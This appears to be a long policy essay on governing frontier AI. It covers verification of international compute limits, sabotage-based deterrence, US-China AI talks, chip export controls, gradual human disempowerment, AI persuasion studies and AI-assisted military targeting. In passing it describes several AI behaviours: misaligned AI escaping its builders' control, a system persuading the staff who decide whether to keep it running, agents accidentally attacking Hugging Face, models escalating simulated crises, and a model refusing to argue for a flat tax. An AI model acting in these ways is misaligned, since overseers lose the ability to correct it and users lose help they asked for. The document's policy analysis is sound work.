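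Whether preparation is worthwhile depends on how likely governments are to need it. Suppose it costs $1 billion a year for ten years, and there is a 10% chance that governments will want to stop AI development in that time. Preparation is then worthwhile if being able to stop would be worth more than $100 billion when the need arises. If the system has only a 50% chance of working, that threshold doubles to $200 billion. The costs in this example are invented, but both thresholds are tiny compared with the damage from a global catastrophe. A sceptic would have to argue that the chance of needing the system is extremely small, or that its danger to liberty outweighs its benefits.

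Governments can also delay some of these measures more safely than others. A legislature can write reporting rules in a year or two and correct them later if they prove too burdensome. Location trackers are harder to add late, because manufacturers have to build them into chips before selling them. Chips sold without trackers may stay in use for years, so a government that waits for proof that it needs tracking will start with many chips it can't easily find.

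## Agreement between rival states

A government that tracks every chip on its own territory can still face dangerous AI from abroad. It can also lose its lead if it slows AI development alone, so leaders who begin a slowdown for good reasons may come under pressure to end it within months.

A country that leads in AI can slow development to gain time for safety work, but however it arranges the slowdown, it can't gain more time than its lead without falling behind. Suppose it is eight months ahead of its only rival. If it stops development, the rival draws level after eight months. If it works at half speed instead, the rival takes 16 months to catch up, but the country does eight months' worth of development in that time, so it still gains only eight months for safety work. To gain more, it needs the rival to slow down too.

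Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) think, in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, that national standards are a promising way to control how people use AI, but less viable where developers are racing to build it. States face much the same incentives as the competing companies in the economists' models, but have no government above them to enforce an agreement.

### What an agreement would need

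Rival governments would first have to see the danger in a similar way, though they would not have to agree on much else. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about most things, but each knew that a nuclear war would destroy it. With AI, each government would have to fear its rival's systems and also believe that its own might escape its control. A leader who fears only losing the AI race will want limits only on the other side.

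Rival states would need to agree on a limit that inspectors can measure. Inspectors can count chips or estimate the number of operations in a training run, but they can't count "safe" models. Compute is a poor measure of danger, though, and governments would have to keep lowering the limit as training came to require less of it. A limit on what models can do would address the danger more directly, but inspectors could apply it only once a model existed, and its developer might hide what it could do.

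Verifying an agreement means checking the sites a state has declared and looking for undeclared ones. Large data centres are hard to hide because they use so much electricity. But inspectors can't tell from outside whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a forbidden one. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. The developer would keep a record of each training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to confirm that the snapshots matched the record.

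Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *f* of the chips at a site are training a banned model, the chance that a random sample of *n* chips includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose a site has a million chips and 10,000 of them are breaking the rules. An inspector who checks 300 at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one violation. If only 1,000 are breaking the rules, the inspector has to check about 3,000 for the same chance. Checking that many is manageable, but it can't detect chips that the state never declared.

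Secrecy is probably a harder problem than sampling. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors mostly check regional powers, and that great powers have not submitted to anything as invasive. A state can let a rival count its missiles without making them less destructive, but a software flaw that its hackers plan to exploit loses its value once the rival knows about it. Similarly, an inspector who sees how a developer trains its models might pass on to the rival the methods that give the country its lead. Engineers could build devices that report only whether a site has kept to the limit, but both states would have to trust them. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that some of these problems may have no technical solution.

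Finally, breaking the agreement has to cost more than it gains. Suppose a state gains *G* if it cheats unnoticed and suffers a penalty *P* if inspectors catch it, which they do with probability *p*. Cheating then pays whenever

(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *P*.

If inspectors catch nine cheats in ten, a penalty slightly above a ninth of the gain is enough to deter cheating, but if they catch only one in ten, the penalty has to be more than nine times the gain. For superintelligence, the gain might be lasting dominance over every other country, and no trade sanction comes close to that. Inspectors would therefore have to catch the cheat before the forbidden model was finished. Nuclear inspectors already aim for similarly early detection, within about a month, if eight kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, go missing.

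### Three designs for international control

Emery-Xu and colleagues compare several ways states might share control of a dangerous technology. The most familiar is non-proliferation, in which countries that have the technology keep it and try to stop others from getting it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states kept their nuclear weapons. Nearly all the others agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections, in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of disarmament talks. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but in 2026 nine countries had them.

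Emery-Xu and colleagues would have the leading states deny chips and model weights to terrorists and small hostile states, and also accept rules on how they use AI themselves. They consider this the only arrangement between several states with a strong precedent for a powerful military technology. Washington and Beijing could both accept it fairly easily, because each would keep its best systems. But that also means the two countries most likely to build an uncontrollable system could go on racing, so the arrangement would do little about loss of control. AI is also harder to keep from others than uranium, because billions of people use AI and many models run on ordinary devices.

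Mutual limits would restrain the leaders in the AI race themselves. States would cap the systems anyone may train, and either inspect each other or have an international body do it. Of these designs, this one deals most directly with the race, but it needs the most intrusive monitoring. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. That is a serious warning, though there have been few such technologies, and none could have escaped its owners' control.

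An international monopoly would give frontier development to a single institution. Monitoring would be simpler, because any other large training run would be a breach, whatever its purpose. But states would give up some of their sovereignty, and whoever ran the institution would have enormous power. A monopoly would end the race but not solve misalignment, so the institution could still build a system it failed to control.

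One country could also get so far ahead that it controlled the technology alone, without any treaty, as the United States briefly did with the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that the next country in that position would show as much restraint as the United States did. They think it is too soon to say which of the negotiated designs is most feasible.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose that states rely on threats. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's chief AI officer. They argue that a state rushing towards superintelligence endangers its rivals, because it may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't.

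A state that seeks dominance through advanced AI gives its rivals a reason to sabotage the project. They could secretly corrupt a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bomb the building. If every government expects this, none should try for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI powers. To keep it stable, states would tell each other in advance which acts would provoke which response, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see some of what happens inside them.

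Three analysts at the RAND Corporation, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence soon after the proposal appeared. The comparison is weak partly because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, while a bid for dominance through AI may look like ordinary commercial progress. A government could therefore act too late if it waited for proof, or start a war over a commercial product if it acted on suspicion.

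Sabotage may also only delay an AI project. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, but Iran replaced them. An AI developer can keep copies of its weights in several places, and its researchers would still know their methods if a data centre burned down. A project with a year's lead would still be ahead after an attack that delayed it by six months.

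The threat may not be credible. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Attacking a country that already has nuclear weapons, as both leading AI powers do, would be far more dangerous. Fear of sabotage might also lead developers to move their work to hidden or fortified sites, which would make any later treaty harder to verify.

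Still, most treaty designs have no way to punish a great power for breaking its word, and the proposal addresses that gap. The threat of sabotage might deter a state from starting a secret training run in breach of a treaty, and it would need no international court. But inspectors would have to define and detect the breach, so the threat works better as part of an agreement than as a replacement for one.

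### The record of other technologies

The United States proposed an international monopoly over atomic energy in June 1946. The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations. A new authority would own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. It also had a secret bomb programme, which the plan would have ended while the Americans still had their weapons. Within three weeks of Baruch's speech, the United States tested another atomic bomb in the Pacific. The Soviet Union never accepted the plan and exploded its first bomb in 1949.

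Arms control worked better once the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 warheads under agreed counting rules, on no more than 1,600 missiles and bombers. Inspectors visited bases and watched the gates of missile factories. The treaty worked partly because missiles are large and easy to count, and partly because each side kept more than enough weapons to destroy the other, so a small amount of cheating would have gained little.

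Under a later treaty, New START, the two countries carried out 328 inspections. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The relationship between the governments had changed, although the missiles were as easy to count as before.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, but broke it almost from the start. It employed tens of thousands of people in a secret germ-weapons programme, many of them at supposedly civilian institutes. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed bad meat and did not admit the truth until 1992. Other governments learned how large the programme was mainly from defectors. The convention provided for no routine inspections, and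 inspectors would have struggled to identify violations anyway, because a factory that makes vaccines can also make weapons.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the gases that were destroying the ozone layer, had several advantages. A few chemical companies made most of the gases. The largest, DuPont, fought regulation for years, then supported an international limit as substitutes became practical. Members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, and a fund helped poorer countries with the cost. Scientists can also detect violations by measuring the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported an unexplained rise in one banned gas. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of it came from eastern China, and emissions fell after Chinese authorities cracked down.

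Scientists have largely held back from cloning humans, with little treaty law to stop them. Scottish scientists produced Dolly the sheep in 1996, the only lamb from 277 attempts, and Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018. No one has credibly shown that they have cloned a baby, although the United Nations passed only a non-binding declaration against it and some countries have no national ban. Most scientists found the idea repugnant, the failure rate made it cruel, and there was little money in it. But one determined researcher was enough to break a related taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison.

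| Technology | Military value | How easily others could see a breach | Who had to hold back | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | Decisive, with no substitute | Moderately easily, with inspectors in mines and plants | Two powers, one far ahead | No agreement |
| Long-range missiles, 1991 | High, but each side had plenty | Easily | Two roughly equal powers | Large cuts, with inspections until relations collapsed |
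| Germ weapons, 1972 | Doubtful for states that had nuclear weapons | With great difficulty | Many states | A huge secret breach |
| Ozone-destroying gases, 1987 | Slight | Easily, by measuring the air | A few large producers, then every country | Success |
| Human cloning, from 1997 | None | With difficulty | Individual scientists | Restraint so far |
| Frontier AI, 2026 | High and rising, with no substitute | Easily for large data centres, with difficulty for what runs in them | Mainly two countries and about a dozen companies | Undecided |

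Frontier AI is closest in military value to atomic energy in 1946. The United States is again asking a rival that is behind to accept limits, and a freeze at today's level would preserve the American lead. AI is harder to observe than missiles but easier to observe than germ weapons. Both comparisons are discouraging. More encouragingly, few countries and companies are at the frontier, though that number will grow if chips spread and training gets cheaper.

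Unlike the atomic bomb and the other technologies discussed here, a misaligned AI system might act against the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a reason to hold back even if it expected its rival to cheat a little. Cloning and the ozone treaty both suggest that restraint lasts longest when people expect to gain little by abandoning it. Whether leaders see AI that way depends on how seriously they take this danger, and American and Chinese officials have so far mostly described AI as a danger from the other country.

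### Talks between the United States and China

The two governments have written down very little about AI.

| Meeting | What the governments put in writing | What officials only said |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | People, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | |
| May 2026, Beijing | China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI | |
| September 2026, Washington | An AI dialogue, with another round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents | Trump wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China did too |
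| November 2026, Shenzhen | China's account had Xi calling for closer coordination to keep AI under human control | People should be involved in any major military action; there would be "joint guardrails" |

At their last meeting, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that China had never made such a statement before. Both governments included it in their official accounts, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The agreement was a promising start, but it probably required neither side to give anything up, since neither had said it wanted AI to launch its missiles. It also has no inspections, and it would be hard to design any that showed whether a human or an AI really makes the decision.

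The September 2026 text went further by creating a dialogue and an incident channel that the two countries could use. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists both, and the White House published matching terms. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that neither side explained which incidents would be serious enough to report or what a report would contain.

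In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said the channel would need each government to require its own large AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and employ technical staff to handle the notifications. Triolo thought a likely trigger was an AI agent that breaks into computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

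The attack on Hugging Face would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese. But OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible until a week after the attack ended, so until then the US government had no warning from the company to pass on. The United States also lacks the first item on Triolo's list, because companies' duty to report incidents comes from state laws and voluntary promises, not a federal statute. The channel could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents accidentally attacked a Chinese power company, an early call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the attack was not an act of war.

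Almost everything new from the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November came from American officials' remarks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted people to be involved in any military decision made with AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this position did not appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it or which military actions count as major. The wording might still allow an AI system to pick a thousand targets for an officer to approve in one afternoon.

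Trump's own account was broader and vaguer. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026) reports that he announced "joint guardrails" while at the White House and told Fox News that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He gave no details and repeated that whoever wins in AI wins.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. This may be the most useful item for controlling AI itself, though it drew less attention. Shared tests would not limit anyone, but two governments that measure danger in the same way could later agree on a threshold. The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN.

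Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first round took place within the two countries' trade consultations. This is an awkward setting for work on AI safety, because trade negotiators can exchange concessions on chips and tariffs but have no particular expertise in misaligned models. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's limited results might be close to the most the relationship allows. At a panel hosted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he said China was close enough to the United States in AI to believe it could catch up, which complicates any talks on cooperation.

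### China's reaction to calls for pacing

Chinese officials saw Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to keep their country behind. A foreign ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state-backed newspaper Global Times called the plan a "Cold War playbook". Their suspicion had some basis, because Amodei also wanted the United States to keep its lead and to tighten controls on exports of AI technology to China, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*.

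China's minister of state security made a similar complaint in an article that weekend. He wrote that some countries used the language of national security to deny others advanced technology, according to The Insider's *Китай обвинил ИИ-компании США в разжигании конфронтации*, a Russian news report. In December Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount". Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao wanted regulation to make AI systems trustworthy without holding the technology back.

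Beijing still sees danger in AI. In its safety framework, China's internet regulator stresses the need to watch for technology that people can no longer control, Mint reports. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control, and in September he sounded more cautious about it than Trump did. China mainly objects to a slowdown that American companies design and that would leave them ahead. It might respond differently to an offer that let it keep pace, but no American official has publicly made one.

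### Whether chip controls buy time or destroy trust

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. The United States had long restricted sales of its best chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent them in other countries. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

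The effect on Chinese developers could be large. In November The Business Times cited unnamed sources who said that Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to rented American chips. Moonshot has an interest in exaggerating the harm, and the rule may leave it some access, but the reported estimate is still a rough guide to how much rented chips matter.

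Supporters argue that the controls give the United States more time to be careful. In the earlier example, a country eight months ahead could stop for eight months before its rival caught up. If controls halved the rival's speed, the leading country could stop for 16 months, or continue at half speed indefinitely without losing its lead. Fewer advanced chips in China also mean fewer places where anyone could train a dangerous model.

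But the controls allow more time for safety only if the leader slows down. If American companies keep going at full speed, they will reach dangerous AI as soon as they would have without the controls, but with a longer lead. Their pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and their government was not asking for longer ones. In an interview covered by The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said American laboratories had to stay ahead as the best defence against Chinese models. Under that policy, the companies would use the extra months to compete rather than to make AI safer.

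Critics say the controls destroy the trust an agreement needs. China has resented them for years. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that Chinese officials objected strongly to the chip restrictions at an earlier round of talks on AI. Xi brought up technology controls again when he agreed to the nuclear statement with Biden. The controls also encourage China to make its own chips. Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the best Nvidia chip they may buy, because they were building up a domestic industry, though he thought it was probably many years behind. An industry that depends on no foreign supplier would be harder for outsiders to monitor under a future treaty.

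The controls have not made agreement impossible. While they were in force, the two countries agreed on nuclear decisions, the incident channel and military AI, and the Shenzhen meeting went ahead in the same week as the new rule. However, none of those agreements required either side to open a data centre to inspectors. States need little mutual trust to promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but they would need far more to let a rival's inspectors examine a frontier developer. Nobody has tested whether China would consider such inspections while the controls remain.

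The United States could also bargain with its chip controls. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* reports that around the May summit the United States eased some of these controls, while China suspended export controls on rare earths and other critical minerals until November. The United States could offer to relax its controls in stages as China admitted inspectors to large data centres, and to accept the same inspections itself. Small steps would avoid the flaw in the Baruch Plan, since neither country would have to give up its main advantage before seeing whether the other kept its word.

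A deal in which the United States lifts its chip export controls in return for inspections gets harder to make as Chinese chips improve, because American chips will be worth less to China. It would also require the United States to treat the controls as temporary, but officials who see the American lead in AI as the country's main protection want to keep them permanently. Lifting the controls without inspections in return would probably please China, but it would speed up Chinese AI development when China has made no promise to slow down.

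## Keeping people in charge once society depends on AI

A treaty could stop every country from training an uncontrollable AI system and still leave people free to hand their work and decisions to the systems they already have. Each handover may be sensible. A hospital saves money if software schedules its operations, and a minister who asks an AI model to draft a bill gets it sooner. But millions of such choices could add up to gradual disempowerment that nobody chose.

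### How people could lose influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote, sue and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a ruler who cares nothing for the population has to keep enough people fed, trained and willing to obey.

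AI could remove that need. In the economy, companies replace workers because their competitors are doing so. Wages then make up a smaller share of income, and companies have less reason to produce what ordinary people want.

A state that relies on AI also depends less on its citizens. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that money comes from wages. A government funded mainly by taxes from AI companies has less reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If its clerks and police are also AI systems, it needs less cooperation from the public.

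So far, people have produced and passed on all of culture, so ideas that ruined their believers tended to die out. If AI systems come to produce most of what people read and hear, harmful ideas could keep spreading even if the people who hold them do badly.

Losses in one area also weaken the defences in the others. People who have lost their wages could normally vote for a share of the profits. But the owners of AI could spend some of those profits on lobbying, officials could take advice from AI systems that favour further automation, and AI-made news could persuade voters that resistance is backward.

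One argument is that competition would keep people from simply ending their reliance on AI. Suppose half of a country's capital belongs to investors who let AI manage it unsupervised and earn 10% a year, and the rest belongs to investors who check every major decision and earn 7%. If everyone reinvests their earnings, the careful investors own a third of the capital after 25 years and a fifth after 50. A tax could cancel the difference in returns, but by then the investors paying it would have most of the money available to oppose it.

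### Whether owners and voters would keep control

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* replies that people would still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, the income from their work goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If they do earn wages, governments can tax them at more than 50%. People with money would also keep deciding which films and ideas find a market.

The essay especially doubts that the most powerful people would lose power. Only a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. Honest AI systems could warn these leaders if they were about to lose control, and a group that small could probably coordinate to prevent it. The essay guesses that a future in which everyone loses power even though developers have solved misalignment is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe caused by misalignment or an extreme concentration of power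 among a few people.

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, similarly argues that the state could tax and redistribute the assets of AI-run corporations, while people kept the power to vote and regulate.

These replies are better at explaining why somebody would stay in charge than why most people would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that only a small fraction of people would own much capital. A world run by fifty owners would not count as AI having dangerous influence, but everyone else would find it just as hard to correct as a world run by AI.

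Defenders of the gradual argument also doubt that people who keep formal power will keep real control. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it. Critics answer that English kings did not lose power unnoticed, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him. That is true of the early losses, but the royal veto fell out of use much more quietly. Queen Anne last used it in 1708, and although nobody has abolished it, a monarch who tried to use it now would cause a crisis.

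*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares a government that depends on AI revenue to states that depend on oil. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, but their citizens do have little say in government. Norway also grew rich on oil but stayed democratic, probably because it was a democracy before it found any. Its history supports the paper's advice to tax the use of AI early, while governments still depend on their citizens.

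Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, doubts that the link between taxes and representation matters so much, because ordinary people have little effective influence now. He thinks the influence they do have rests largely on what they could do if ignored, including refusing to work, and that AI would remove that threat. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that citizens living on state payments might have to become something like full-time activists, with each group campaigning for a larger share.

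### The objection that people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that these scenarios describe many ways in which one loss leads to another, but hardly any in which a loss provokes the public to stop the next one. In the past, people harmed by new machines organised against them. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. AI threatens highly skilled workers, who may be better at organising.

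Jedlička also doubts that every country would follow the same path. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, and the Communist Party can control how fast AI spreads in China. People might also react so strongly to the mere expectation of superintelligence that they redirect AI development before superintelligence arrives. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity".

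American voters gave this view some support in 2026, when opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local contests. But resistance can fail, and Jedlička accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. Hollywood's writers won limits on the use of AI in 2023 after a 148-day strike, which worked because the studios needed scripts. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that kind of bargaining power, so the objection is most convincing for the years before that happens.

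Resistance would also meet opposition. Jedlička expects people whose jobs and investments depend on AI to form a powerful group that supports AI, and accepts that disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it. The criticism is therefore a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but a weaker reason to expect people to end up in charge.

### Experiments on persuasion

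If AI systems could change people's minds at will, votes and ownership would offer little protection. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI can change people's minds in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how far each kind of persuader moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat.

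| Persuader | Preparation | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues supplied a week ahead | 6.9 points |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About three hours of live practice | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | About eight more hours, using a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 points |
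| AI models | Instructions to persuade by giving information | About 13 points |

The AI models had an advantage largely because they wrote more than the debaters, and faster. They averaged 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the models to human speed and length, they only tied with the coached debaters. Across the experiments, conversations with more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up.

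In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the neutral chat, canvassers raised donations by 6.6% of the bonus and an AI model by 21.3%. The effect on donations had disappeared in a retest about four and a half months later. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect on opinion had also fallen, from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

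Participants had agreed to have these conversations. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) studied something closer to everyday use. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had the ordinary chatbot and then one openly persuasive conversation. The covert chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

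Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot make anyone sit through an argument. Other evidence supports this. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that AI models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But Tadepalli looked for signs of such persuasion outside studies and found none (*Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026).

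This is reassuring about elections, but less so about officials and executives who use AI for advice. Someone who asks a model every day which policy to choose is raising the subject themselves and wants to hear an argument, which is more like the open conversation than eight weeks of occasional hints. A misaligned system would also need to persuade only a few people, such as the staff who decide whether to keep it running. Neither experiment tested people making decisions in their own jobs.

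Developers gain influence too, because they decide what their models will argue for. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model refused to advocate a flat tax in five of ten trials. It also found that people were harder to persuade when they were told beforehand that the chatbot was meant to persuade them. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that even a general warning helps. Such warnings are easy to give, but they depend on someone knowing the system's purpose and being willing to reveal it.

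### Dependence at work

Most workplaces could still manage without AI. According to Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% use it daily. Fortune reported in December, citing Census Bureau figures, that a quarter of US businesses use AI, though more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do. In McKinsey's August survey, 37% of companies reported some effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

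The companies that build AI depend on it far more. In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated over a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers reviewed it. By December 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. Some of Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right and they spend as many hours on checking as before, each piece of work gets about a twelfth of the attention. Human oversight may therefore become a formality first at AI companies, whose systems most need it.

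People can also lose skills they no longer practise. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The decline appeared within months, but the study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have contributed.

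### Choosing targets in the war with Iran

Armies are delegating irreversible decisions to AI. The US military's Maven system, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence to help officers find and select targets. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Newsweek reported that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the Iran war, which began on 28 February 2026.

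One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision, and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude played in the strike.

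The value of a person's final decision depends on how long they have to make it and what else they can check. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that about 20 soldiers using Maven could match a targeting operation that had needed some 2,000 people in the Iraq war. If everyone works 12 hours and there are 1,000 targets, 2,000 people can spend an average of 24 working hours on each target, while 20 people can spend about 14 minutes. Nobody has published how many people approved the strikes on Iran, so these figures only illustrate how much scrutiny a smaller team can give.

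More time might not have saved the school. If an old record wrongly listed the building as military, the software could have processed the record correctly, and an officer who checked the same record would also have taken the building for a military one. Palantir's statement and the officials' criticism could then both be true. A human check adds real protection only if the reviewer has a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph, and enough authority to delay the strike.

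Reviewers may also learn to trust the machine. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery mistook a British Tornado jet for an enemy missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. The soldiers had the authority to hold fire, but only about a minute to decide. A British inquiry found that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

Future systems may suggest strategy as well as targets. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes an experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated the conflicts, sometimes suddenly. Those models are now old, but a commander with minutes to respond would have trouble telling a sound recommendation from a reckless one.

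### Social norms

Norms can restrain people where no law applies, and some formed quickly in 2026. Education Week reported in September that New York City had announced a ban on generative AI for elementary and middle school students, and Los Angeles a moratorium for all students. Children who learn to write and calculate unaided may be better able to check AI later, but the evidence is limited. A Stanford review of 1,686 papers found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI explained things or set exercises than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

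Mathematicians are trying to protect the human role in research. According to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026), thousands have signed the Leiden Declaration, which reserves credit for people. However, OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists Claude as an author. About half of new mathematics papers now disclose contributions from AI, so the norm governs credit more than the work itself. If mathematicians followed the norm without disclosing AI's part, it could hide how little they had contributed.

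Mathematics may also lose the people it needs to check AI's work. In an October survey of 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, about 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months.

Users' attachment to chatbots, however, makes it harder to switch them off. When OpenAI removed its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, attached users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within days. This delayed the model's withdrawal from ChatGPT until February 2026 but did not prevent it. Jedlička cites research in which young children bonded within days with robots that could not speak. A generation that grows up with talking companions may object more strongly to switching them off. It might also rebel against them, as people often do when they feel their freedom is being limited.

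### Signs that authority has become a formality

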